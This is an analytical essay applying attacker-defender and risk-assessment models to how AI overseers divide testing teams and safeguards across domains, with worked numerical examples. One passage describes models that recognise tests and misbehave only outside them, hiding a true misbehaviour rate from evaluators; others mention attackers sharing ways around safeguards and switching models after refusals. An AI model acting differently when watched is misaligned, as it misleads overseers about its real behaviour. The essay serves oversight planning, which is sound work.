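Their main example works even if the defender keeps the analysis secret. An attacker can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has spent nothing on defending against it. Spending the whole budget on one attack cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, while splitting the budget cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the number of deaths doesn't affect which attack they choose.

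An attacker with no further information will choose B, so the defender should put all its oversight into B. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which still has a 30% chance of success. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker can't do research | Attacker can research B |
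|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 |

With research, defending B alone saves 540,000 lives compared with no defence, and splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender mistakenly assumed that the attacker's best choice on today's information would be the attacker's eventual choice.

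Brown and Cox list three pairs of attack probabilities for A and B that fit the same facts. The pairs are 0 and 1 with no useful research, 0.4 and 0.6 if the attacker can research B, and 0.3 and 0.42 if the attacker can research both and prefers A when both would work. (A later sentence lists the possible values for A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but the 1 should be 0.) They recommend choosing a defence that does reasonably well across all such possibilities.

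In the third case the probabilities add up to 0.72, because the attacker gives up if neither attack would work. Brown and Cox conclude that this case carries the lowest risk and that better-informed attackers may sometimes be less of a threat, but their own numbers seem to contradict this. Attacks are less common, but every one succeeds, so the expected number of deaths in an undefended population is 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker knows nothing.

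An attacker's research matters to the defender only if it could change the attacker's choice. Suppose it would move B's chance of success to either 40% or 80%, and A's to either 25% or 35%. The attacker would choose B whatever the result, so the value of information is zero and the defender should still protect B. A defender can therefore ignore much of what an attacker might learn.

The example also leaves out a simpler kind of adaptation, which requires no research. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defences would choose A if the whole budget went to B. Expected deaths would then be 300,000, compared with 120,000 if the budget were split.

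### When the records mislead

In Brown and Cox's last example, a defender has records of 2,111 attacks. Type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%, so A looks like the one to defend against. But the attackers know that some of their members are much better trained than others.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
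| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite members carried out most of the A attacks. If better defences against A pushed everyone to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can happen without an intelligent opponent, as when a hospital has a high death rate because it treats the sickest patients. Elite members chose A in almost every case even though they could succeed 91% of the time with B, so B must have had some drawback that the table doesn't show, and it might continue to deter them. The 91% figure is also based on only 11 attacks.

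If one technique for getting round a model's safeguards succeeds more often than another in a company's logs, that may be because skilled users prefer it. The company should separate users by skill, as far as it can, before deciding which technique to block.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins replied in a one-page letter, *Letter to the Editor* (2011), which Brown and Cox quote in their rejoinder. Ezell complained about toy examples and said that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations of PRA that he had already admitted in his own paper. He also thought they had missed the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack.

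Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for information that the terrorists have and the analysts don't. They added that in such cases an attacker's probabilities may be mathematically undefined from the defender's point of view.

This goes too far. A card player doesn't know what an opponent is holding but can still work out the odds. In the example with attacks A and B, suppose the defender thinks there is a probability r that the attacker can research B. Expected deaths are 60,000 + 120,000r if the defender puts everything into B, and 120,000 + 24,000r if the defender splits the budget. Splitting is better if r is above 0.625, so a defender who considers research unlikely should put everything into B, even though that might turn out to be the wrong choice.

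Brown and Cox's argument is stronger, though, when the attacker has an option that the defender hasn't thought of, because estimating probabilities more carefully won't add that option to the tree. Ezell was right that analysts can consider an opponent's knowledge, but they still have to write down what the opponent might learn and how that would change the opponent's choice. A single probability of attack doesn't show whether they have done this.

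### How well experts predict opponents

Brown and Cox also argued that experts' forecasts about political leaders and fighters tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Their evidence was Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, based on forecasts he collected from hundreds of experts over many years.

Later research is much more favorable to forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team. The best volunteers did far better than chance year after year, and brief training and teamwork improved the forecasts. A 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and erred mainly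 by being less confident than their record justified.

So the claim that experts predict no better than chance is out of date in general. But most of the tournament questions were about public events within the next year or so, such as elections and border clashes, not about which weapon a secret group would choose. The people whose actions were being predicted were also unlikely to see the forecasts. There have been too few cases of bioterrorism to test whether experts can predict it.

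A high score can also mislead. Ezell cited a US military system for predicting international crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. An evaluation that Brown and Cox quote found that simple models could nearly reach that target using past events and a few facts such as population. But a model that just repeats the past misses the start of every new conflict.

### Where estimates still work

Brown and Cox's examples show that probabilistic risk assessment can't treat a thinking opponent just like an earthquake. They don't show how often the difference would change a decision, and in their own example it does so only if the research is good enough to make the attacker switch. They also don't show that estimates are useless against attackers who know little and have few options. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker might learn,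 but they criticize the Department of Homeland Security for not doing so.

The two approaches can be combined. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, study a framework for decisions with both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes. The defender models the attacker's decision but puts probabilities on what the attacker wants and believes, so the output is a range of likely attacks instead of a single optimal one. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, apply several methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material, to see how the results depend on whether terrorists' choices are treated as uncertain events or as decisions. Parnell had chaired the committee that criticised DHS, so by then at least one of the critics was treating the choice between the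 two approaches as the analyst's to make.

Treating every threat as adaptive just to be safe would also be a mistake, and it can lose more lives than treating an adaptive threat as fixed. In the example with attacks A and B, a defender who splits the budget when the attacker can't do research loses 60,000 more lives than necessary, compared with 36,000 for one who puts everything into B when the attacker can do research.

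### Adaptation in AI domains

People who deliberately misuse AI adapt to very different degrees. Scammers make many attempts, see the results quickly and can adapt within minutes. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may get only one serious attempt, and may not understand the science well enough to tell good advice from bad. DHS's point about poorly informed terrorists applies here, so a PRA-style estimate may be reasonable for an amateur. It is less reasonable for a state programme, which can do its own research and reach the same result in several ways.

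Downloadable models make research easier for attackers. Someone who tests requests on a company's servers risks losing the account and leaves a record for investigators. With a model on a private computer, the same person can make thousands of attempts unseen, find what works and then try it on a stronger model with similar weaknesses. This is like researching B before choosing between A and B.

Ordinary malfunctions suit PRA well because they don't adapt to evade auditors. If a transcription system drops the word "not" in one note out of 5,000, a large enough sample will show that. Estimates still go out of date, because the error rate will change when the developer updates the system or when hospitals use it for new kinds of appointment.

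The developer of a malfunctioning system might adapt to an audit, even though the malfunction itself does not. A company that knows which 500 recordings an auditor uses can tune its system to those recordings and leave its other errors unfixed. The overseer therefore has to keep the recordings secret as well as run the test.

Slow social harms, such as overreliance on chatbots, are similar. Nobody is trying to make people lose skills, and people don't become more dependent in places where researchers aren't looking. But companies respond to rules. If a regulator limited the length of conversations, a company that profits from heavy use could encourage more frequent short ones. An overseer can therefore estimate the present harm with ordinary surveys, but should consider how companies would react before estimating a new rule's effect.

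Models that behave differently when they detect a test are the hardest to classify as adaptive or not. By 2026, developers and outside evaluators had reported that advanced models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and that this can change their behaviour. This matters even if the model has no plan or hostile intent. Training may have rewarded one behaviour in situations that look like tests and another elsewhere.

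Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of some kind, recognises 80% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests will make this estimate more precise, but the true rate will still be five times higher. In a PRA, the wrong figure would go into every scenario that involves the model. The testers would do better to make the tests more like real work, or to compare the results with what monitors find once people are using the model.

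### Sorting the domains

An overseer can judge reasonably well whether a threat will adapt by asking three questions. Can the source of harm see or guess what the overseer is doing? Can it switch to another route? Can it learn whether a route will work before committing to it?

| Source of harm | Sees oversight? | Switches routes? | Learns first? | How to use estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised fraud | Yes, when accounts close | Yes, cheaply | Yes, by trial and error | Subtract displacement from any expected benefit |
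| Amateur seeking a biological weapon | Partly, from refusals | Only among a few options | A little | Use a PRA, then check the obvious alternative routes |
| State hacking programme | Probably | Yes | Yes, often unseen | Don't rely on one probability of attack |
| Transcription errors | No | No | No | Use a PRA and incident records |
| Overreliance on chatbots | No, though companies do | Only as companies change products | No | Use surveys, and repeat them when products or rules change |
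| Model that recognises tests | Sometimes | Yes, outside the test | Possibly, during training | Check test results against behaviour in use |

If the answer to all three questions is no, the overseer can estimate the risk once and update it when the technology changes. If the source can see oversight and switch routes, the overseer needs a new estimate for each plan it is considering. If the source can also learn before acting, the overseer may predict the wrong choice even with a well-calibrated estimate, so it needs a plan that works against several possible choices.

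Whether a threat will adapt depends on the source of the harm, so the answer can vary within a domain. Cyberattacks can come from criminals who adapt quickly or from AI agents that break into a system by accident during a test. Insurance claims processed by AI may contain random errors and deliberate fraud. It would be sensible to classify the scenarios within each domain before classifying the domain as a whole.

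An overseer who doesn't know whether a source adapts can sometimes find out by experiment. A group of AI companies could tighten fraud monitoring at some of their services for three months and leave it unchanged at the rest. If, after allowing for the general trend, confirmed scams fell by 1,000 a month at the services with stricter monitoring and rose by 600 at the others, about 60% of those 1,000 scams had moved. That is close to the 63% at which the fraud team should start auditing hospitals instead. The real figure could be higher, since some scammers would have moved to models outside the experiment.

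## Dividing a budget when attackers can choose

If attackers can switch targets, the risk in each domain depends on where the examiners go. In attacker-defender models, the defender therefore divides the whole budget among several targets in one decision, and an attacker then picks the best remaining target.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best way to divide defences against chance with the best way to divide them against an attacker who can choose where to strike. It assumes linear effects, so each extra unit of defence at a site does as much good as the one before. The defender should then concentrate resources where they achieve the most if the threat is chance, but spread them if it is an attacker, to reduce the damage an attack could do at the most vulnerable sites.

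### Ten teams and three domains

Suppose an overseer has ten teams and expects one harm this year. If the overseer misses it, the loss will be £100 million in domain A, £60 million in B or £30 million in C. The overseer misses every harm in a domain with no teams, and each team assigned to a domain cuts the chance of missing a harm there by 0.1. The expected loss from a harm, in millions of pounds, is therefore 100 − 10*a* in A with *a* teams, 60 − 6*b* in B with *b* teams, and 30 − 3*c* in C with *c* teams.

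If the harm arises by chance, with probabilities of 0.2 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.3 in C, the expected loss without oversight is 20 + 30 + 9, or £59 million. Each team reduces this by 0.2 × 10, or £2 million, in A; by 0.5 × 6, or £3 million, in B; and by 0.3 × 3, or £0.9 million, in C. The tenth team in B reduces the loss by as much as the first, so all ten should go there. The overseer then catches everything in B and nothing elsewhere, and the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 30, or £29 million.

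An attacker who sees this plan will choose A and cause a loss of £100 million, which is as bad as having no teams.

The minimax allocation makes the worst loss an attacker could choose as small as possible. The first four teams go to A, which reduces its loss to £60 million, the same as B's. After that, the overseer has to lower both together, because the attacker will choose whichever is higher. Setting 100 − 10*a* equal to 60 − 6*b*, with *a* + *b* = 10, gives 6.25 teams in A and 3.75 in B, with one team splitting its time. An attack on either then costs £37.5 million. C gets no teams because an attack there costs only £30 million, and it would get none unless the overseer had more than twelve teams.

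If the harm arises by chance, the minimax plan has an expected loss of 0.2 × 37.5 + 0.5 × 37.5 + 0.3 × 30, or £35.25 million. The table also includes a plan that divides the teams in proportion to each domain's expected loss, roughly the approach that RAND called next best for city grants.

| Plan | Teams in A, B and C | Expected loss from chance | Loss from an attacker who sees the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
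| Concentrated | 0, 10, 0 | £29m | £100m |
| Proportional | 3.4, 5.1, 1.5 | £35.6m | £66.1m |
| Minimax | 6.25, 3.75, 0 | £35.25m | £37.5m |

Golany and colleagues point out that proportional division, though common, is not the best answer to either problem. In this example, it does slightly worse than the minimax plan even when harms occur by chance.

### How likely an attacker has to be

An overseer often won't know which kind of threat it faces. Let *q* be the probability that the harm comes from an attacker who can see the plan. The concentrated plan has an expected loss of 29(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, and the minimax plan has an expected loss of 35.25(1 − *q*) + 37.5*q*. The two losses are equal when 68.75*q* = 6.25, so *q* is 1/11, or about 9%, and spreading the teams is better when *q* is higher than that.

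The threshold is low because moving one team from B to A raises the expected loss from chance by only £1 million but reduces the loss from an attacker by £10 million. Halving every team's effectiveness would halve both figures and leave the threshold at 9%. But if 70% of chance harms arose in B and only 10% in A, moving a team would add £3.2 million to the expected loss from chance instead of £1 million, and the threshold would be about 24%.

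Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made the same comparison using RAND's data on 47 American urban areas and the $675 million that DHS gave out in 2004. They assumed that each extra dollar spent in a city has less effect than the one before. In their main tests, the plan designed for a strategic attacker did at least as well as the alternative whenever the chance of facing such an attacker was 27% or more, and often when it was much lower. When they varied the budget, this threshold stayed below 42%.

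Under the paper's least favourable assumption about how much protection the money buys, the best plan against a mostly strategic attacker gave New York $298 million, compared with the $47 million it had received from DHS. Chicago got $171 million, and almost all the rest went to San Francisco, Washington and Los Angeles. Philadelphia got about half a million dollars, and the other 41 areas got nothing.

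These results probably overstate the strategic plan's advantage. In the main tests, the attackers who ignored defences still chose among the most valuable cities, which the strategic plan protects. Shan and Zhuang also used RAND's expected property losses as the value of each city to an attacker, although those losses already took into account how likely an attack there was. Wrongly assuming that attackers are strategic can also be the worse mistake. In Brown and Cox's example, wrongly assuming that the attacker would do research led to more deaths than wrongly assuming the opposite. An overseer should work out the threshold for its own domains.

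### When nobody knows what the attacker wants

The minimax overseer assumes that the attacker wants to cause as much loss as possible. Real attackers may want money or publicity instead. Vicki Bier and the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson modeled a defender who has only a probability distribution for what the attacker wants. If an attack on target 1 succeeds, the attacker gains *a*₁ and the defender loses *d*₁, and likewise for target 2. Attacks succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, which the defender can spend money to lower. The attacker chooses target 1 when *a*₁*p*₁ is greater than *a*₂*p*₂.

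As Bier explains, the attacker in this model makes a single attack, sees the defences perfectly and knows what the defender values. Each extra dollar spent on a target buys less protection than the one before, and no finite amount of spending makes a target completely safe. The attacker's aims don't depend on the defences, so the model excludes hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge.

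The defender should leave a target undefended if it is worth much less than the others and the budget is tight. Even if an attack there is certain to succeed, the attacker would probably do better attacking another target, as with domain C in the example. Bier concludes that it may be best not to spend much on extra protection for small states.

Having many similar targets leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an attacker will hit one of 1,000 hospitals this year, causing £10 million in losses, and the defender can't tell which. Protecting one hospital perfectly saves at most £10,000 a year on average, so it probably isn't worth doing at any of them. This assumes that the targets look alike to the defender, and that the defender has no fixed budget and weighs the cost of protection against the losses it prevents. If one hospital is much more likely to be hit, defending that one alone can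 make sense. AI oversight has only a few domains, but it covers thousands of products and organisations, and checking each of them would resemble guarding every hospital.

### Too much protection

A defender can also make one target too safe, even if the protection is free. Suppose a successful attack costs £100 million in domain A and £30 million in domain C. Attacks on A succeed 50% of the time, and the overseer can't change that. Attacks on C succeed 40% of the time, and a free upgrade would cut this to 10%. The attacker is equally likely to care only about A or to value success in C twice as much as success in A.

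An attacker who cares only about A causes an expected loss of £50 million with or without the upgrade. Before the upgrade, the other kind of attacker chooses C, which is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to them, over A, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the expected loss is £12 million. After the upgrade, C is worth only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so this attacker switches to A and the expected loss is £50 million. The free upgrade therefore raises the overall expected loss from £31 million to £50 million.

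Leaving fraud victims exposed so that criminals stay away from hospitals would be hard to justify, and the overseer would need to know a lot about the criminals to be sure it would work. The more practical lesson is to stop adding protection to a domain that attackers have mostly abandoned.

### Why one budget can beat several

Separate defenders have a reason to push attacks onto each other. Suppose an attacker will target the less protected of two companies, or choose at random if they are equally protected. An attack has a 50% chance of success, and a successful one costs the victim £10 million. Either company can spend £2 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a successful attack against it to 40%.

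If neither company buys safeguards, each expects to lose £2.5 million. If only one buys them, the attacker targets the other, so the buyer pays £2 million and the other expects to lose £5 million. If both buy them, each pays £2 million and expects to lose another £2 million, or £4 million in total. Each company is therefore better off buying safeguards whatever the other does. But when both do, their combined expected cost is £8 million, compared with £5 million if neither does, so a single owner of both companies wouldn't buy them.

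Bier reports this result for identical targets and defenders who have no fixed budget and ignore each other's losses. She adds that agencies within one government can behave like separate defenders, since an aviation agency may not care if its measures push attacks onto trains.

AI developers may have the opposite problem. When a criminal uses a company's model to write scam messages, people outside the company bear most of the loss, so the company has too little reason to spend. Bier notes that people can also underspend on computer security, because protecting one machine stops viruses from spreading to others. With either problem, somebody needs to consider everyone's losses together, but for AI this will often mean spending more.

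### When to announce the defences

Bier's model also gives defenders a reason to announce their plans. A defender who does so can still choose the plan it would have used in secret, or may find a better one that steers the attacker towards a less harmful target. If the model's assumptions hold, announcing the plan is, on average, at least as good for the defender as keeping it secret.

Openness can also deter an attack altogether. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) gives an example in which an attacker who can see a defence of 1.5 units or more gives up. A secret defence can't achieve this, because if the attacker were sure to stay away, the defender would save the money, and an attacker who expected that would attack.

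Bier suggests that secrecy might be better in several situations. An attacker may not know which computers hold valuable files, so guarding only those computers would give them away. Some defences also can't be spread thinly. An airline can't put a tenth of an air marshal on every flight, so it helps to hide which flights have one. Most inspections have the same problem, which is the reason to randomise them. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are weak. Extra protection at a weak site reduces the danger there, but it may also reveal the weakness.

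For AI, it seems sensible to announce strong safeguards that can deter people, such as identity checks for sensitive biological work, and to keep quiet about unfixed flaws and the exact tests. If some domains had no examiners, publishing the number in each domain would mostly help attackers.

An attacker may also decide that no attack is worthwhile. In the version of the model that Bier and the two economists published in 2007, better alternatives to attacking can raise or lower the best amount of defence. If attacks are otherwise almost certain, better alternatives make defence more useful, because a little more protection may then deter the attacker. If the alternatives are already excellent, attacks are rare and there is little to defend against. The risk of punishment works in a similar way. Keohane and Zeckhauser doubted that threats of retaliation could be the main way to contain terrorists.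 The threat of prison probably works better on a fraudster whose bank accounts the police can trace than on one who works for a hostile government.

### Attacks and accidents in one budget

Most overseers face both attackers and accidents. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes this case in a broader study of how to divide a budget, using the example of a health system that must prepare for both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. Zhuang and Bier added attackers who choose how hard to try as well as where to attack. In both models, a defender who spends money on both kinds of threat should divide it so that the last dollar spent on each is equally useful. It is hard to predict what a dollar spent defending against attackers will achieve, because they may respond by trying harder.

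In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the attacker's chance of success is *a*/[10(*a* + *d* + 1)], where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is the defence. Suppose success is worth 500 units of effort to the attacker. With no defence, the attacker's best effort is about 6.1 units, and the chance of success is 8.6%. If the defender adds 11.5 units of defence, the attacker's best effort rises to 12.5 units, and the chance of success falls to 5%. A defender who expected the attacker's effort to stay the same would have predicted 3.3%. With more defence than this, the attacker would reduce their effort, and at 49 units they would give up.

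Adding a target can also change how a defender divides spending between attacks and accidents. In another of their examples, a defender with one target spends one unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing on natural disasters. If the defender also has a second target that the attacker values much more, the defender leaves the first open to terrorism, spends 0.4 units protecting it from natural disasters, and spends 0.5 units protecting the second from terrorism.

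Zhuang and Bier expect protection against terrorists to become less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, because terrorists have more alternatives to attack. They suggest that DHS might have overemphasised terrorism at the expense of natural disasters. Their model is meant for general insights rather than specific decisions, and it assumes that each side knows the other's aims and abilities. But the argument applies well to AI, where it adds to the case for auditing for malfunctions when scammers can easily switch models.

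### Evidence that attackers move

The best-known evidence of displacement concerns airport security. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the number of attacks of each type changed after a new policy began. Their model allowed each number to depend on earlier numbers of every type. They found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking and assassinations. Stronger embassy security led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

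Some attacks fell together. Metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, for example, so protection in one place can sometimes help elsewhere.

The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders re-analysed a 1978 study of the metal detectors and found that other complex attacks had replaced hijackings about one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, describes a review of five studies in which tighter airport security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are far from independent.

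Counting incidents doesn't show whether the policy was worthwhile. A hijacker may take a hundred hostages and a kidnapper only one, so replacing hijackings with kidnappings could spare many people, while replacing them with assassinations could lead to more deaths. A summary from Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The evidence makes displacement very plausible but doesn't provide a rate that an AI overseer could use.

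### Switching between AI models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an AI example. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own equipment.

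Some groups already use several models, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as increasingly common. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) gives examples from the same investigation. A Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be another company's video model, and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used it to refine phishing tools that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had banned a group that Anthropic had recently reported.

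A group may use several models for reasons other than displacement. The Russian group, for example, may have wanted video. But a group that already has accounts with several providers can probably replace any one provider quickly.

Attackers still lose something when they switch to another model. The security company ReliaQuest describes criminals weighing a model's capability and reliability against its price and how much control they have over it. Criminals who want better results are still drawn to the leading companies' models, so they keep sharing ways around those models' safeguards. If 60 of every 100 blocked scam campaigns restart on a weaker model and make half as much money there, blocking them still cuts losses by 70%. The cut would be 40% if the restarted campaigns made as much as before. Similarly, Bier argues that occasional small attacks can show that a defence is working,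 if the attackers would otherwise have launched larger ones.

That cost may be falling. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that the agencies accept they can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools from malicious users. If so, restricting one company's model mainly delays attackers, though even a few months' delay may help defenders fix their software.

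These cases don't show how often blocked users move, how many give up, or how much worse they do afterwards. Companies see only the people who use their own services, and careless people are easier to catch. An overseer would need an experiment like the one on fraud monitoring to estimate a rate.

### Where the models fit AI badly

Attacker-defender models usually have one attacker, whereas AI companies face many at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over about eight months in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The number of attackers doesn't matter much if they all want the same thing and can choose freely. Shan and Zhuang prove that in their model the best division doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, and the loss rises in proportion to that likelihood.

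It matters more if attackers have different skills. Suppose the overseer with ten teams faces ten attackers, eight of whom can only commit fraud, in domain B. The other two can attack anywhere. If all ten teams go to B, the fraudsters achieve nothing and the other two attackers cause losses of £100 million each in A, or £200 million in total. Under the minimax plan, each of the ten attackers causes a loss of £37.5 million, or £375 million in total. Concentrating on B is still better, even though one attacker in five can adapt, well above the 9% threshold. With attackers like these, spreading the teams is better only if more than 37.5% of the attackers can adapt. An overseer therefore needs to know how many attackers can adapt and what the rest can do.

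Losses are also far more uncertain than the example suggests. A minimax plan ignores probabilities, so one extreme estimate can send most of the budget to a single area. If someone persuades the overseer that an attack in A would cost £10 billion instead of £100 million, the plan puts 9.94 of the ten teams there. Underestimates are dangerous too. If an attack in C would actually cost £90 million, an attacker who knows this will strike there, where there are no teams.

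The overseer could recalculate the plan with low and high losses for each domain, then choose a division that does tolerably well in all the cases. It could also limit any one domain's share of the budget unless there is separate evidence that an attack there is feasible. Neither method is very satisfying, because somebody has to choose the range of losses and the limit, but both are probably safer than a plan that depends on one number nobody can check.

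The biggest difference is that a guard can stop an attack, while an evaluator can only report that one would work. The example assumed that somebody fixes every problem the teams find. Suppose developers fix only half of the problems found in A and all of those found in B. Each team in A then reduces the loss by £5 million instead of £10 million, so the overseer solves 100 − 5*a* = 60 − 6*b*. The minimax plan puts 9.1 teams in A and 0.9 in B, and the worst loss rises to £54.5 million.

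The plan moves teams towards domain A, where developers ignore half the teams' findings, because attackers will go there. The overseer would need 16.25 teams instead of ten to get the worst loss back to £37.5 million by testing alone. It could achieve the same result with ten teams by persuading or requiring developers to fix everything the teams find in A. If developers fixed nothing in A, the overseer should use its teams elsewhere while it seeks the authority to make developers act.

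Attackers respond to safeguards rather than to evaluations. A scammer cares whether a model will write scam messages, and doesn't know or care how many people tested it for fraud. So an overseer can often reassign its evaluators without causing attackers to switch to other harms, until a developer changes its safeguards as a result.

### Safeguards that cover several domains

If an attacker can always move to the next domain, it makes sense to fund protection that covers several at once. Powell considers border defence, intelligence and counter-terrorist operations, which can protect every site if they succeed. Zhuang and Bier have doubts about protecting large numbers of targets, but those doubts don't extend to intelligence and border security. Bier also thinks that when there are too many targets to defend, raising the cost of attacking may work better than strengthening them one by one.

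AI developers have several options of this kind. They can verify the identity of customers who want sensitive capabilities, detect attempts to bypass safeguards whatever the purpose, and stop banned users from opening new accounts. Protecting a model from theft helps in every domain where a thief could misuse it. Limiting what an AI agent can do without approval reduces harm from accidents as well as attacks.

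In the three-domain example, suppose a team working on a shared safeguard cuts the chance of missing a harm by 0.07 in every domain, while a specialist team still cuts it by 0.1 in only one domain. The table shows two ways to use the ten teams.

| Plan | Loss in A, B and C | Expected loss from chance | Worst loss from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten teams on the shared safeguard | £30m, £18m, £9m | £17.7m | £30m |
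| 8.33 on the shared safeguard and 1.67 in A | £25m, £25m, £12.5m | £21.25m | £25m |

Both plans protect better than any specialist plan, against harms that occur by chance and against an attacker. The overseer no longer has to give up much protection against one to get protection against the other. For this to work, a shared team needs to be only slightly more than half as effective in each domain as a specialist team. If the overseer had to defend more domains, the required effectiveness would be even lower.

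The main danger of a shared safeguard is that one failure exposes every domain. Under the second plan, if the shared safeguard fails completely and an attacker notices, the loss is £83 million in A, where only the specialists remain. If specialist teams never fail this way, the second plan is still better when the chance of such a failure is below about 21%. Developers can lower that chance by combining safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as identity checks and software that reads conversations. A few specialists are also needed because someone must recognise a dangerous biological request before any shared system can learn to block it.

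A shared safeguard at one company can still push attackers to another. Companies can reduce this by exchanging information about the people they ban, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do to some extent. Such exchanges won't help with models that people run on their own computers, but banks, advertising platforms and messaging services can act whichever model a criminal uses. In one romance scam that OpenAI disrupted, criminals probably based in Cambodia found Indonesian men through paid social media ads, moved the conversations to Telegram and collected money by bank transfer and digital wallet. They could have replaced ChatGPT with another model fairly easily, but they would still have needed a way to reach victims and collect the money.

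## Choosing how deeply to test each domain

After an overseer assigns its teams to domains, each team has to decide how much testing to do. An automated test might take an afternoon, while a trial with human volunteers can take months and use specialists whom other teams need.

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change what somebody does. Economists measure a test's worth by its value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when the decision-maker learns the result before deciding.

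### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that may be dangerous. If it is, releasing it without safeguards would cause £100 million of harm. Safeguards would cost £5 million and prevent all of that harm. The developer can first run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of £10 million, so without a test the developer should pay £5 million for safeguards. With the test, the developer can add safeguards only if the test flags the model. This happens in 17% of all cases (8% where the model is dangerous and 9% where it is safe), so safeguards cost £0.85 million on average. In another 2% of all cases, the model is dangerous but the test misses it, which adds £2 million to the expected cost. The total expected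 cost falls from £5 million to £2.85 million, so the test is worth up to £2.15 million.

Now suppose the chance of danger is 40%. If the model passes the test, the chance falls only to about 13%, and releasing it without safeguards would still have an expected cost of £13 million. The developer should therefore add safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

In this example, safeguards are the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The test can move the developer's estimate across that threshold only if the estimate starts between about 0.7% and 19%. The test is worth most, about £3.3 million, when the estimate starts at exactly 5%, because the two choices are then equally good and any evidence helps the developer choose between them.

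So the riskiest domain may need safeguards immediately, while evaluators may do more good in a domain where the decision is still open. This depends on how good the test is and how much the safeguards cost. With a 40% chance of danger, a test that caught more than 93% of dangerous models would lower the expected cost. The original test would also lower it, from £20 million to £15.6 million, if the only way to remove the harm were to delay the release at a cost of £20 million.

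Real safeguards also fail sometimes, unlike the ones in the example. In a high-risk domain, it will often make sense to switch from testing whether the model is dangerous to testing whether people can get past its safeguards.

### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include software that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the danger threshold for these protections. It used them because it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, as its policy required for release without them.

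Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it really needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing after its previous model because it expected the risk to rise with each release.

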